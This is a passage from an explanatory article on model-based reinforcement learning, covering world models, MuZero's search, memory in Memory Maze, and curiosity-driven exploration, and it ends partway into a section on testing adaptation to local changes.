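On its own, this loss can lead to collapse, where the encoder produces the same $z$ for every image. DreamerV3's losses guard against the same failure. EfficientZero counters it with its reward and value losses, and many other agents train on randomly shifted copies of each image. When Morihira and colleagues removed the shifts from one such agent, DreamerPro, its performance fell close to that of a Dreamer with no visual objective. But shifting can blur or remove a tiny target, and adding it to R2-Dreamer made the agent clearly worse on the tasks with shrunken objects.

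R2-Dreamer prevents collapse with a different loss, which its developers took from computer vision:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its embedding. $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a batch of training data, between entry $i$ of a list computed from the latent state and entry $j$ of the embedding. The first sum is small when matching entries rise and fall together. An entry that never changes can't correlate with anything, so the first sum stays large if the encoder collapses. The second sum penalizes entries that duplicate each other, which pushes the model to use its whole capacity.

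R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the image of the same moment, which is a weakness when the agent has to remember things. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used the same loss but compared a prediction made from the past with the embedding of the next image. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, clearly beat DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks that involve finding things in 3D rooms. Almost all of the gain disappeared when they changed only the target back to the current image. They also trained a separate decoder afterwards to see what each latent state contained. In Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, a relevant object could appear at one moment and fade at the next even though the scene had not changed, while in NE-Dreamer it stayed.

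All agents in that comparison had 12 million parameters and trained for 50 million steps. Hafner and colleagues gave DreamerV3 200 million parameters and 100 million steps on the same family of tasks, so the result may not hold at that scale. Bredis and colleagues also leave open whether their method can match reconstruction where fine visual detail matters. *Dreamer-CDP* is another sign that a world model can be learned without reconstructing pixels. It predicts its own internal representation instead, and it matched the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft.

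Moving backgrounds are a risk for this approach as well as for reconstruction. A ceiling fan is irrelevant to the task, but it turns predictably, so the model can lower its loss by tracking it. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to cope with such distractions but leave testing this to future work.

### Lower prediction error, worse decisions

The model that drew a perfect background but left out the target is an example of objective mismatch. Developers train a world model to predict well, but the agent needs to make good decisions, and improving one doesn't always improve the other.

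Limited capacity is part of the problem. A perfect model would serve every purpose, but a real one has to make errors somewhere. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model of a given kind with the most accurate predictions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of that kind is. In their experiments on a small four-room grid, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict accurately, especially when the models were small.

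Planning itself causes the rest of the trouble, because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth at most 5. One model predicts 99 of them exactly but gives a plan worth 0 a score of 10. Its average error is only 0.1, yet the planner picks the worthless plan. A second model overrates every plan by 0.2, which doubles the average error but keeps the plans in the right order, so the planner picks the best one.

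Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that developers of recent video-generating world models have run into this old reinforcement learning problem again. They surveyed how such models are evaluated and found that realistic images were often treated as evidence that a model was useful for making decisions. They accept judging a video generator by its videos, but if the model is supposed to help an agent act, they want to see whether it predicts the effects of actions the agent did not take, and whether its ranking of policies matches how well those policies perform in the real environment.

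### How MuZero searches

MuZero's search repeats the following steps before each move:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into a latent state, the root of a tree.
2. Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree. In each state it takes the action with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average return found so far after that action, $N$ counts how often the search has taken it, $\pi$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, and $c$ is about 1.25.

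3. On reaching an action that it has not tried there, it asks the model for the reward and the next latent state, and adds that state to the tree with its predicted value and policy.
4. It combines the predicted rewards and the value into a return, and updates $Q$ and $N$ for every action on the path back to the root.

After a fixed number of rounds, often 50, the agent chooses its real move based on how often the search took each action at the root. These counts are also training targets for the policy network, which learns to pick the actions the search favored without running a search.

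The policy network strongly influences which actions the search tries. After 50 rounds, an untried action gets a bonus of 4.4 if the network gives it a probability of 50%. If the network gives it 1%, the bonus is only 0.09, and the search may never try it.

### What the model can tell a planner

That bias appears to save time, but it also hides a weakness of the model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on pole balancing, a lunar landing game and the Atari game Breakout, then tested how well the learned models predicted the rewards from a sequence of actions. The predictions were nearly perfect over a few steps of the agents' own behaviour but got worse over longer sequences. Errors also tended to be larger for sequences an agent was less likely to choose.

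He and colleagues tested how this affected planning by making the search rely on the model alone. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search failed completely in lunar landing and Breakout. In pole balancing it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the policy network's guidance, the search improved on the network's own choices in pole balancing and lunar landing, but not in Breakout.

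So the policy network keeps the search among actions for which the model has data. This makes MuZero work, but it also limits how much planning can improve on the agent's current policy. The results also show that training with a loss inspired by value equivalence does not guarantee a value-equivalent model. The three tasks are small and have no randomness or hidden information. He and colleagues suspect that models trained with richer losses, such as reconstruction, would generalize better when data are scarce.

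### Planning to learn and planning to act

If the search can't go far beyond the policy, its main use may be to train the policy. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this by switching MuZero's search on and off for different purposes. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. On the paper's scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full agent 100.

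| What the agent uses the search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100 |

Search helped mostly during training, when it gave the policy better targets and led the agent into more useful situations. After training, the agent usually didn't need it. Search in the final test helped a lot only in small-board Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum. Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go.

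More planning sometimes hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of planning rounds in the final test to 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual setting. Performance collapsed when they used a search that expands all actions evenly, even with the real simulator in place of the learned model, so model errors could not have been the cause in that case. The value estimates were unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes. A planner can therefore fail even with a perfect model if it can't accurately evaluate the states it reaches.

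These experiments are several years old and concern one agent. TD-MPC2, from 2024, also plans in its latent space while acting. In tests by Morihira and colleagues, R2-Dreamer and DreamerV3, which don't plan when they act, performed about as well as TD-MPC2 across the standard control and robot-arm tasks. That fits the older finding, but the agents differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of planning. However, on Atari games with only two hours of play, Hafner and colleagues report that EfficientZero, which searches before each move, scored highest, ahead of DreamerV3. EfficientZero also restarted levels early to get more varied data, so its lead may not be due to the search.

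### Are perception and planning required?

Perception is strictly necessary only in that the latent state must differ between situations that call for different actions. It doesn't have to contain a picture of them. In practice, DreamerV3 needed a learning signal richer than reward to learn such a state, and several such signals work. An agent with one fixed task can discard a lot of detail, but one that will face new tasks has to keep details it doesn't need yet. This is a reason to prefer reconstruction or self-prediction to a purely value-based loss.

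An agent can score highly on the tasks it trained on without planning while it acts, as DreamerV3 does, though planning made a large difference to MuZero in Go. Planning should help more when something changes after training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and then moving them to new ones. Search with the learned model helped only slightly. Search with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below what they would have achieved by training on the new mazes.

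They changed the mazes but not the reward, so the example of the corridor agent, which turns round when the reward moves, is still a better argument for planning than their results suggest. But that agent needed a complete model of the corridor, and an agent that had only walked down it in one direction would not have one.

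## Memory: acting on what is no longer in view

The agent in the corridor always knew which cell it was in. If all three cells looked alike, it could not tell how far away the exit was, even with a complete model of the corridor, and would have to work out its position from the moves it had made. Most realistic environments have this problem, which researchers call partial observability. A robot cannot see behind itself, and a Minecraft player cannot see into a closed chest.

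### Belief states

The ideal memory is a belief state, a summary of the past that holds everything relevant to predicting the future. In simple cases, it consists of a probability for each possible situation.

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the left or the right room. The agent looks into the left room, where the light is poor. If the key is there, the agent spots it 80% of the time. It sees nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the key is in the left room is now

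$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{nothing}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{6}$$

so the agent should try the right room. If it looks left again and still sees nothing, the probability falls to 1/26. The image was the same both times, but the belief changed. The agent can also forget the first look, because the number 1/6 contains everything useful about it.

If the situation can change between looks, the agent has to predict before it corrects:

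$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of situation $s$, $P$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the chance of observing $o$ in $s'$. The sum is a world model's prediction, and $O$ corrects it with the new observation. DreamerV3 similarly predicts $z_t$ from memory and then computes it again from the image.

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Six objects in a maze with 100 free cells, for example, can be arranged in nearly a trillion ways. As Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues explain in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn an approximate summary instead. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore treats memory as part of estimating the current state, not as an optional module.

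### Where an agent can keep the past

A recurrent network rewrites a fixed-size list of numbers at every step, so each step takes little computation however long the episode lasts. But the network is hard to train because the learning signal has to travel back through every step. If the signal shrinks by a tenth at each step, only 0.003% of it is left after 100 steps.

A transformer keeps the recent steps themselves and learns which of them matter for each prediction. It can look up details anywhere in its context window, but has no direct access to anything older. Standard transformers also need four times as much computation to process a sequence twice as long.

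State-space layers are recurrent too, but their update is linear:

$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + B u_n$$

where $u_n$ is the new input and $x_n$ the memory. Because the update is linear, a computer can process a whole training sequence in parallel. $A$ sets how fast old inputs fade. If it were the single number 0.9, almost nothing would remain after 100 steps, while at 0.99 about 37% would. Real layers use a matrix whose starting values help to preserve the history.

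An external store keeps facts in separate slots. *MemWM* (2026), for example, adds a learned bank of slots to a JEPA-style model. The notes that some language-model agents write for themselves are also external stores. Finally, an agent can keep training while it acts, so that recent experience changes its networks' weights.

### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces a test designed to make memory the main difficulty. The agent sees a random maze from the inside, and the colour of the image border tells it which object to find. Touching the right object earns one point and brings a new target. The maze and the objects stay fixed for the whole episode, which lasts 1,000 to 4,000 steps, so an agent that remembers the layout can go straight to each target.

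One person experienced in first-person games played ten recorded episodes at each size. They scored slowly at first and faster later, as expected if the task depends on memory. The agents trained for 100 million steps. IMPALA is a model-free agent with a recurrent policy. "Dreamer" here refers to the second generation of that agent.

| Average score | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
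| Shortest paths with a full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over in training | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| The same, also trained on object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

Dreamer normally learned from excerpts of 48 steps and began each with a blank memory, so it had little chance to learn to remember for longer. Carrying the recurrent state from one excerpt to the next helped at every maze size. Training the model to predict where the objects were helped much more in the larger mazes. This used information that an ordinary agent does not get, but it shows that the same network could have remembered more with a better training objective. Pasukonis and colleagues suspect that IMPALA did better in the largest mazes because a model-free agent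 keeps only what the task requires, while Dreamer's training pushes it to remember everything it sees.

### Replacing the recurrent part

Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, replaced DreamerV3's recurrent network with state-space layers. To make parallel training possible, they also removed $h_t$ from the encoder's inputs, leaving only the current image to compute $z_t$. The agent, R2I, ran up to nine times as fast as DreamerV3.

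In a simple test where the first observation determines the correct final action, DreamerV3 could learn the task with gaps of up to about 30 steps between the two, and R2I with gaps of up to about 100. After 400 million steps in Memory Maze, R2I beat the human score in every maze but the largest. That score came from ten episodes by one player, so it is a weak measure of human ability.

The policy also needed access to the agent's memory. In R2I, the layers carry forward a state, $x_t$, and pass a different output, $h_t$, to the predictors. In memory-intensive tasks, learning could break down when the policy received only $h_t$, but it worked when the policy received $x_t$.

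### Ten seconds of Minecraft

Dreamer 4 has a context window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. The earlier Minecraft models that Hafner and colleagues compared it with had windows of 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, but a player can easily need information from more than 9.6 seconds ago. Suppose someone playing inside the model looks into a chest, walks away and returns 15 seconds later. The frames that showed the chest's contents have left the window, so the model can only generate plausible contents.

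Forgetting of this kind may be one reason the model's inventories change, although Hafner and colleagues list the two faults separately. The real game stores the correct inventory, which the agent can open and check. In imagination, only the model tracks the inventory, so a policy can practise with planks it never made. The written list of 25 instructions probably also hid some of the effects of forgetting during the test, since the agent did not have to remember which stage it had reached.

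### Learning the maze while walking through it

Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put memory into the weights. An agent's weights normally contain what all mazes have in common, and only its latent state or context contains the layout of the present one. Their method lets the weights learn the present maze too:

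1. At the start of each test episode, the agent copies its trained world model, actor and critic, and opens a second, empty replay buffer.
2. It takes one step and stores the result.
3. It updates the world model on a batch drawn half from the present episode and half from old training data.
4. It improves the actor and critic on sequences imagined in the updated model, then returns to step 2.

The next episode starts from the original weights. The encoder and decoder stay fixed because a wall looks the same wherever it is. The loss is DreamerV3's without the reconstruction term.

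Burchi and colleagues added this procedure to DreamerV3, R2I and TWISTER, a Dreamer-like agent with a transformer. They first tested the agents in a flat version of Memory Maze, where the agent sees only the nine cells around it. In the largest flat maze, the procedure raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0, TWISTER's from 72.0 to 240.1 and R2I's from 171.6 to 244.3. A person averaged 201.0 over ten episodes.

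They also tested which parts of the method mattered. DreamerV3 scored 117.6 when it trained only on the current episode, because it overfitted to its first few observations. With only old data, it scored 47.0, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Without the dynamics and representation losses, it scored 12.3, while removing the reward and continuation losses made almost no difference.

The gains were smaller in the original three-dimensional mazes. Each cell below gives the score without the method, then with it, after 100 million training steps unless noted.

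| Agent | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 32.7 → 32.5 | 33.0 → 37.8 | 22.1 → 32.5 | 6.0 → 7.9 |
| TWISTER | 28.2 → 30.6 | 33.5 → 42.1 | 29.7 → 42.3 | 23.1 → 31.5 |
| R2I | 32.5 → 32.3 | 45.9 → 47.8 | 45.9 → 53.0 | 20.3 → 29.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 33.7 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 52.4 | 60.1 → 63.0 | 42.0 → 54.1 |

The best agent still falls short of the human score of 67.7 in the largest maze. Its advantage over plain R2I grew as it saw more of the maze, and by the end of a 4,000-step episode it was collecting 53.7% more reward per step.

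The gain may not all come from memory, because the agent also practises in the maze it is in. When Burchi and colleagues updated the world model but not the actor and critic, R2I scored 158.5 in the largest flat maze, less than with no updates at all. The latent states had shifted, and the old policy no longer worked properly with them. The effects of memory and practice are therefore hard to separate in this method.

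It is also slow. An episode in the largest maze took R2I about 39 minutes, although it covers less than 17 minutes of movement at the maze's four steps per second. Updating less often saves time, and DreamerV3 still reached 152.9 in the flat maze with one update every four steps.

### Facts that go out of date

A remembered fact can become wrong because the agent moves. If an object is three metres ahead and the agent walks two metres towards it, the object is now one metre ahead. In *Perception into Imagination*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) built an external store that makes this correction even during imagination. It records where the agent saw each object and recalculates the object's direction and distance as the imagined agent moves.

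After a million steps in the 13×13 Memory Maze, the new agent scored 30.37 and DreamerV3 scored 2.90. A version of the new agent in which only the policy and critic could read the store directly scored 23.37, and one in which the information arrived only through the encoder scored 14.18. The comparison with DreamerV3 overstates the advantage of the new agent, whose object detector and motion estimator had already learned from labelled simulator data that isn't counted in the million steps.

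Li and colleagues also froze the remembered positions during imagination. In another simulated maze, giving the reward predictor these frozen positions cut the score from 18.52 to 3.37, so using an outdated memory can be worse than using no memory.

Remembered facts can also become outdated when the world changes. Shchendrigin and colleagues tested this with a chain of corridors, each beginning with a sign that applies only to the next junction. With ten corridors of random length up to ten steps, a model-free agent with an LSTM, a recurrent network that learns what to forget, succeeded every time. A transformer agent succeeded in 1% of episodes, and two agents with more structured memories never succeeded. The transformer did little better than guessing even with one corridor, so its difficulty may be learning from rare rewards rather than forgetting old signs. In a harder task, the agents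 had to track three coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new places, and all of them failed completely.

### When more memory doesn't help

Longer memory adds little when the current view contains what the agent needs. R2I performed about as well as DreamerV3 on Atari games and simulated control tasks, where the last few frames are usually enough. Test-time training raised DreamerV3's average from 776.2 to 788.2 on 20 control tasks and from 109.5% to 111.1% of the human score on 26 Atari games. In the smallest Memory Maze, R2I and DreamerV3 both scored close to the maximum.

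A good world model can also reduce how much an agent needs to store. *MemoWM* (2026) describes an agent that stores only what is important for its tasks and hard for its world model to recover. For example, if the model has learned that every level has an exit behind the last door, the agent doesn't need to store that fact. Selective storage greatly reduced memory use without hurting performance. The best balance between a larger model and a larger store depended on how far back the agent had to remember.

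### Design or scale

Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can explore, is the best example of memory that comes with scale. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model can recall what a place looked like up to a minute earlier. They call this consistency "an emergent capability" because the model has no explicit three-dimensional map. Its successor, Genie 4, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Genie 4 world model adds audio, more realistic worlds* (2026). Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift, as Popular AI reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026).

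But Genie 3's developers did give it access to the past, since it refers back to earlier frames as it generates new ones. They did not design how it uses those frames to keep a place consistent. Size alone did little for DreamerV3. In tests by Burchi and colleagues, it had more parameters than any other agent, 200.7 million, but scored lowest in the largest maze. R2I had fewer than half as many parameters and scored more than three times as high.

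An agent needs memory to do as well as possible in tasks like these, and there is a proof that sufficiently capable agents must have something like a belief state. This memory need not be a separate module, but so far developers have had to give the agent some way to carry past information forward and a training signal that makes it use that information.

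## Curiosity: choosing what experience to learn from

No memory or latent state can supply what the agent has never experienced. After one walk down the corridor, the agent's model contained nothing about moving up. Much larger models have the same kind of gap. When Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model only on recordings of Minecraft's main world, it made poor predictions in the Nether, an underworld full of lava and red blocks. An agent can fill such gaps if it has a reason to look for new experience. Because reward drives a reinforcement learning agent, the reason is usually intrinsic motivation, a reward the agent generates for itself.

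### How the data limit the model

In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward. They then used the data it had collected to train policies for running backward and for flipping in either direction, entirely on a world model's predictions. These policies did about as badly as ones trained on data from random movements. The body and physics were the same for all the tasks, but an agent learning to run forward has little reason to try anything else.

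*Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) compared a curious agent with one that acted at random. Both could move around a simulated room and push an object if it was in view and close enough. The random agent was in a position to push it 0.4% of the time, and the curious agent 59%. Curiosity made the agent's model better at working out, from images before and after a push, which forces the agent had applied (44.4% accuracy against 39.8%), but slightly worse at judging the agent's own forward movement when no object was in reach (92.3% against 94.2%).

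### Three families of intrinsic reward

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, divide intrinsic rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency.

Curiosity rewards the agent for reaching things its model does not yet know. In the simplest version, the reward is the prediction error:

$$r_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $f$ is the model's prediction and $s_{t+1}$ is the actual next state. As the model learns a transition, the reward for it shrinks, so the agent seeks out other transitions.

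Entropy rewards the agent for visiting states unlike those it has visited before, even if they are easy to predict. A common measure is the distance to a neighbour in memory:

$$r_t = \lVert \phi(s_t) - \phi^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $\phi(s_t)$ is a compact description of the state and $\phi^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar description in the agent's store. The far end of a long, empty corridor earns almost nothing for prediction error, because it looks just as expected, but its distance from earlier states can still earn an entropy reward.

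Competency rewards the agent for producing outcomes that it can tell apart. In one well-known method, DIAYN, the agent draws a random skill number $z$ at the start of an episode, and a classifier $q$ tries to recognize the skill from the states the agent reaches:

$$r_t = \ln q(z \mid s_t) - \ln p(z)$$

With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and $\ln 50$, about 3.9, if it identifies the skill with certainty. The agent might learn to walk left for skill 1 and right for skill 2. Other methods in this family reward empowerment, which is high where the agent's actions can lead to many distinguishable outcomes.

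### The noisy television

A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction error may stay forever in front of a television showing random static, which is a well-known flaw of this reward. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the reward never fades. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the agent learns, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment that more data cannot remove.

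In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. *CIG* (2026) describes a similar problem in a button puzzle, where pressing the centre button also gives a robot an unpredictable colour, so an agent can collect reward by pressing that button repeatedly.

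The flaw can ruin the world model as well as the policy. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Half the cells had a fixed pattern, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. Agents with different rewards explored for 35,000 steps, and the table shows how far their models' final predictions were from the fixed patterns.

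| What the agent got rewarded for | Error on the fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement in prediction after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

Guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid.

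The third row, learning progress, is an old remedy that rewards the drop in error after the model trains on a transition. This drop should be near zero for static. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that chose its activities this way and avoided both what it could already predict and what it could not learn. But the drop after a single update is a noisy measure of progress. Bhaskara and Wang instead trained a second network to estimate how much error would remain for each transition, and subtracted that estimate from the error. Their grid has no obstacles, so random movement is an unusually strong baseline, and they have not yet tried the method on images or larger tasks.

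### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore, the agent that Sekar and colleagues introduced, deals with static differently and also makes use of the world model to explore. Beside the main model, it trains five small networks to predict the next image in compressed form. Its reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$D(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \bar\mu)^2$$

where $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average and $K$ is 5. In an unfamiliar place, the networks might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for some quantity, for a reward of 0.1. Once they have learned the right value, they agree and the reward is zero. With enough data they also agree about the static, because all five settle on 0.5. They are still wrong about every pixel, but they no longer disagree.

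The agent can compute this reward without knowing what really happens next, so it can look for disagreement in imagined sequences. An agent that relies on prediction error finds out that a room was interesting only after visiting it, when the room is already less new. Plan2Explore trains an exploration policy on imagined sequences to lead the agent towards places where it expects its networks to disagree. The agent then acts, adds the results to its data, retrains everything and repeats. It did worse when Sekar and colleagues limited it to looking one step beyond its stored experience.

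After exploring, the agent receives a reward function and uses it to label its old data. It learns to predict this reward and trains a new policy in imagination, without taking another step in the environment. On 20 simulated control tasks from images, Plan2Explore came close to a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward all along. It also did well on all four cheetah tasks. Earlier methods had already planned for novelty from a short list of numbers describing the state. Plan2Explore made this work from images, and it became the template for the largest comparison so far.

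### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues built nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competency rewards into DreamerV3. They also varied whether the world model learned its latent state by reconstruction (DreamerV3), by predicting the next embedding (NE-Dreamer) or by matching the current one (R2-Dreamer). The intrinsic reward affected the world model only through the experience the agent collected, so differences between rewards reflect the value of that experience.

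After exploration, a separate policy learned the task in imagination, with no practice on the task itself. The scores below are percentages of the score of an agent trained on the task.

| Environment | Input | Exploration steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 simulated control tasks | body-state readings, such as joint positions | 1 million | many rewards reach about 100% |
| Craftax, a fast version of Crafter | images | 5 million | the best reward reaches 51% |

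Several rewards, including the disagreement reward from Plan2Explore, tied for best on the control tasks. In Craftax, plain prediction error did very well, while many entropy and competency rewards that had beaten random exploration on the control tasks did not help.

Another experiment suggests that images were not the cause of the lower scores in Craftax. Agents explored with a simulated two-legged walker, and new policies then had to make it stand, walk and run. With the right combination of reward and world model, these policies did nearly as well as task-trained agents, whether the input was images or body-state readings. The right combination depended on the input. R2-Dreamer could do very well with body-state readings, but with images, curiosity and entropy rewards worked better with reconstruction. Competency rewards fell far behind with images, perhaps because their estimates of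 what the agent can control become unreliable when the input is large.

Keller and colleagues think Craftax is harder because its achievements build on one another. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent has to find materials and combine them in the right order. That is plausible, but Craftax also uses a different kind of action and lacks realistic physics, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. Success was similarly limited in a simulated kitchen, where one of the 24 rewards led to a 100% success rate at the microwave task, but none led to success with the hinged cabinet.

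Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, but part of their lead comes from the summary ranking, which averages the best four of the nine curiosity rewards but all four entropy rewards. In a comparison of adaptation to new tasks across nine settings, the entropy reward Proto-RL gained 25.8% on average, more than the 23.8% for Never Give Up, the curiosity reward that did best in Craftax. Complicated rewards often did no better than simple ones. Plain prediction error gained 17.7%, compared with 12.8% for a version that learns its own features. The disagreement reward gained 19.8%, compared with 10.7% for the more elaborate reward from *CIG*.

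### Adapting to a task

In a second test, the agents could practice on the task. They kept their world model and replay buffer but started with a new policy. After 500,000 steps in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

Never Give Up multiplies two measures of novelty. The first is high if a state differs from others in the same episode. The second is high if the agent has rarely met anything like that state in all its episodes, judged by how badly one network predicts the output of a fixed network with random weights. Multiplying the two leads the agent to states that are new on both timescales. Keller and colleagues suggest that the method works well in Craftax because it adds a memory that the world model lacks. However, their version compares a state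 only with others in the same imagined 15-step sequence during practice, so this memory is very short, and their explanation remains a guess.

The saving of 2.6 million steps also excludes the five million steps of exploration. For one task, exploring first took 5.5 million steps in total, against 3.1 million for learning the task directly. If further tasks in the same world brought equal savings, exploring first would take fewer steps overall from the second task on. Keller and colleagues tested only one reward function in Craftax, so they have not shown this.

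### More imagination, worse adaptation

The new policy can train in imagination for any length of time before it practices on the real task. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates. For the walker with images, more updates improved results both before and after real practice. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave better initial scores than 5,000 but made the agent worse at adapting afterwards. With 500,000 updates, the initial scores did not improve further and the agent adapted much worse.

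They attribute this to the model predicting familiar situations well and the next stage of the game poorly. Suppose the model has learned how to collect wood but has seen too little iron to predict what iron is useful for. A policy trained in this model for a long time becomes very good at collecting wood and rarely tries anything else. In the real game it keeps collecting wood, so the agent gets little of the experience that would correct the model. A policy with less training varies its actions more and may find iron sooner.

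The longest setting isn't fully comparable to the others, because its policy trained alongside the world model during exploration instead of starting fresh afterwards. But the decline already appears between 5,000 and 50,000 updates, where the policies don't differ in this way. Extra practice in imagination can't replace missing experience, and it can make the agent slower to collect that experience.

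### When an agent needs its own motivation

DreamerV3 found diamonds without any of these rewards, relying on its twelve milestones and a small bonus for varied actions. To see how much milestones help, suppose a reward requires ten correct actions in a row, with four choices each time. Random play succeeds about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). If each correct action earns its own reward and the agent remembers what worked, it needs about four attempts per action, or 40 in all.

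Burda and colleagues found much the same in their maze when it had no television. The maze had nine rooms, and the only reward was in the one furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while those that were also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues expect intrinsic rewards to be of little use when the task already gives frequent rewards. Results from Craftax fit this. Craftax rewards milestones much like those in DreamerV3's Minecraft, and an agent trained on these rewards scored about twice as much as the best purely curious agent.

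Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with curiosity as the only reward, and the better version outscored random play in about three quarters of them. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates new patterns, and losing sends the player back to a familiar screen, so a curious agent learns to keep the ball in play. Game designers tend to put new things where players make progress, which helps curious agents score points. Curiosity may be a poorer guide in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

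Dreamer 4 needed no curiosity because it learned from recordings of people playing. This approach works as long as the recordings cover what the agent will need, but it can fail when they don't, as it did in the Nether.

Self-generated motivation is necessary in practice when the reward is too rare to find by chance and nobody has provided milestones or examples. It isn't strictly necessary, because an agent that acts at random would eventually find the goal of the maze, and rewards or recordings from people can shorten the search. Self-generated motivation is also the best option here when an agent must prepare for tasks that nobody has specified yet, since the cheetah that only practised running forward was rewarded at every step and still learned too little to run backward.

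## Noticing and repairing a wrong model

An agent that has explored thoroughly can still end up with a wrong model if the world changes afterward. Its policy may also reach places it never explored, where the model's predictions are little better than guesses. Some remedies change the data the agent learns from. Others make the agent check its predictions, which is closer to the self-monitoring that DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 lack.

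### A test for local changes

To test whether a rat or a person is using an internal model, neuroscientists change one part of a task and check whether behaviour adapts elsewhere. In 2020, Harm van Seijen and colleagues turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the test. The environment has two rewarding places, T1 and T2. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it before the episode ends.

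1. In the first phase, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. Episodes start anywhere, and the agent learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere.
2. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1, and nothing tells the agent so. Every training episode now starts inside the zone around T1. The agent sees the new reward but cannot go back to T2.
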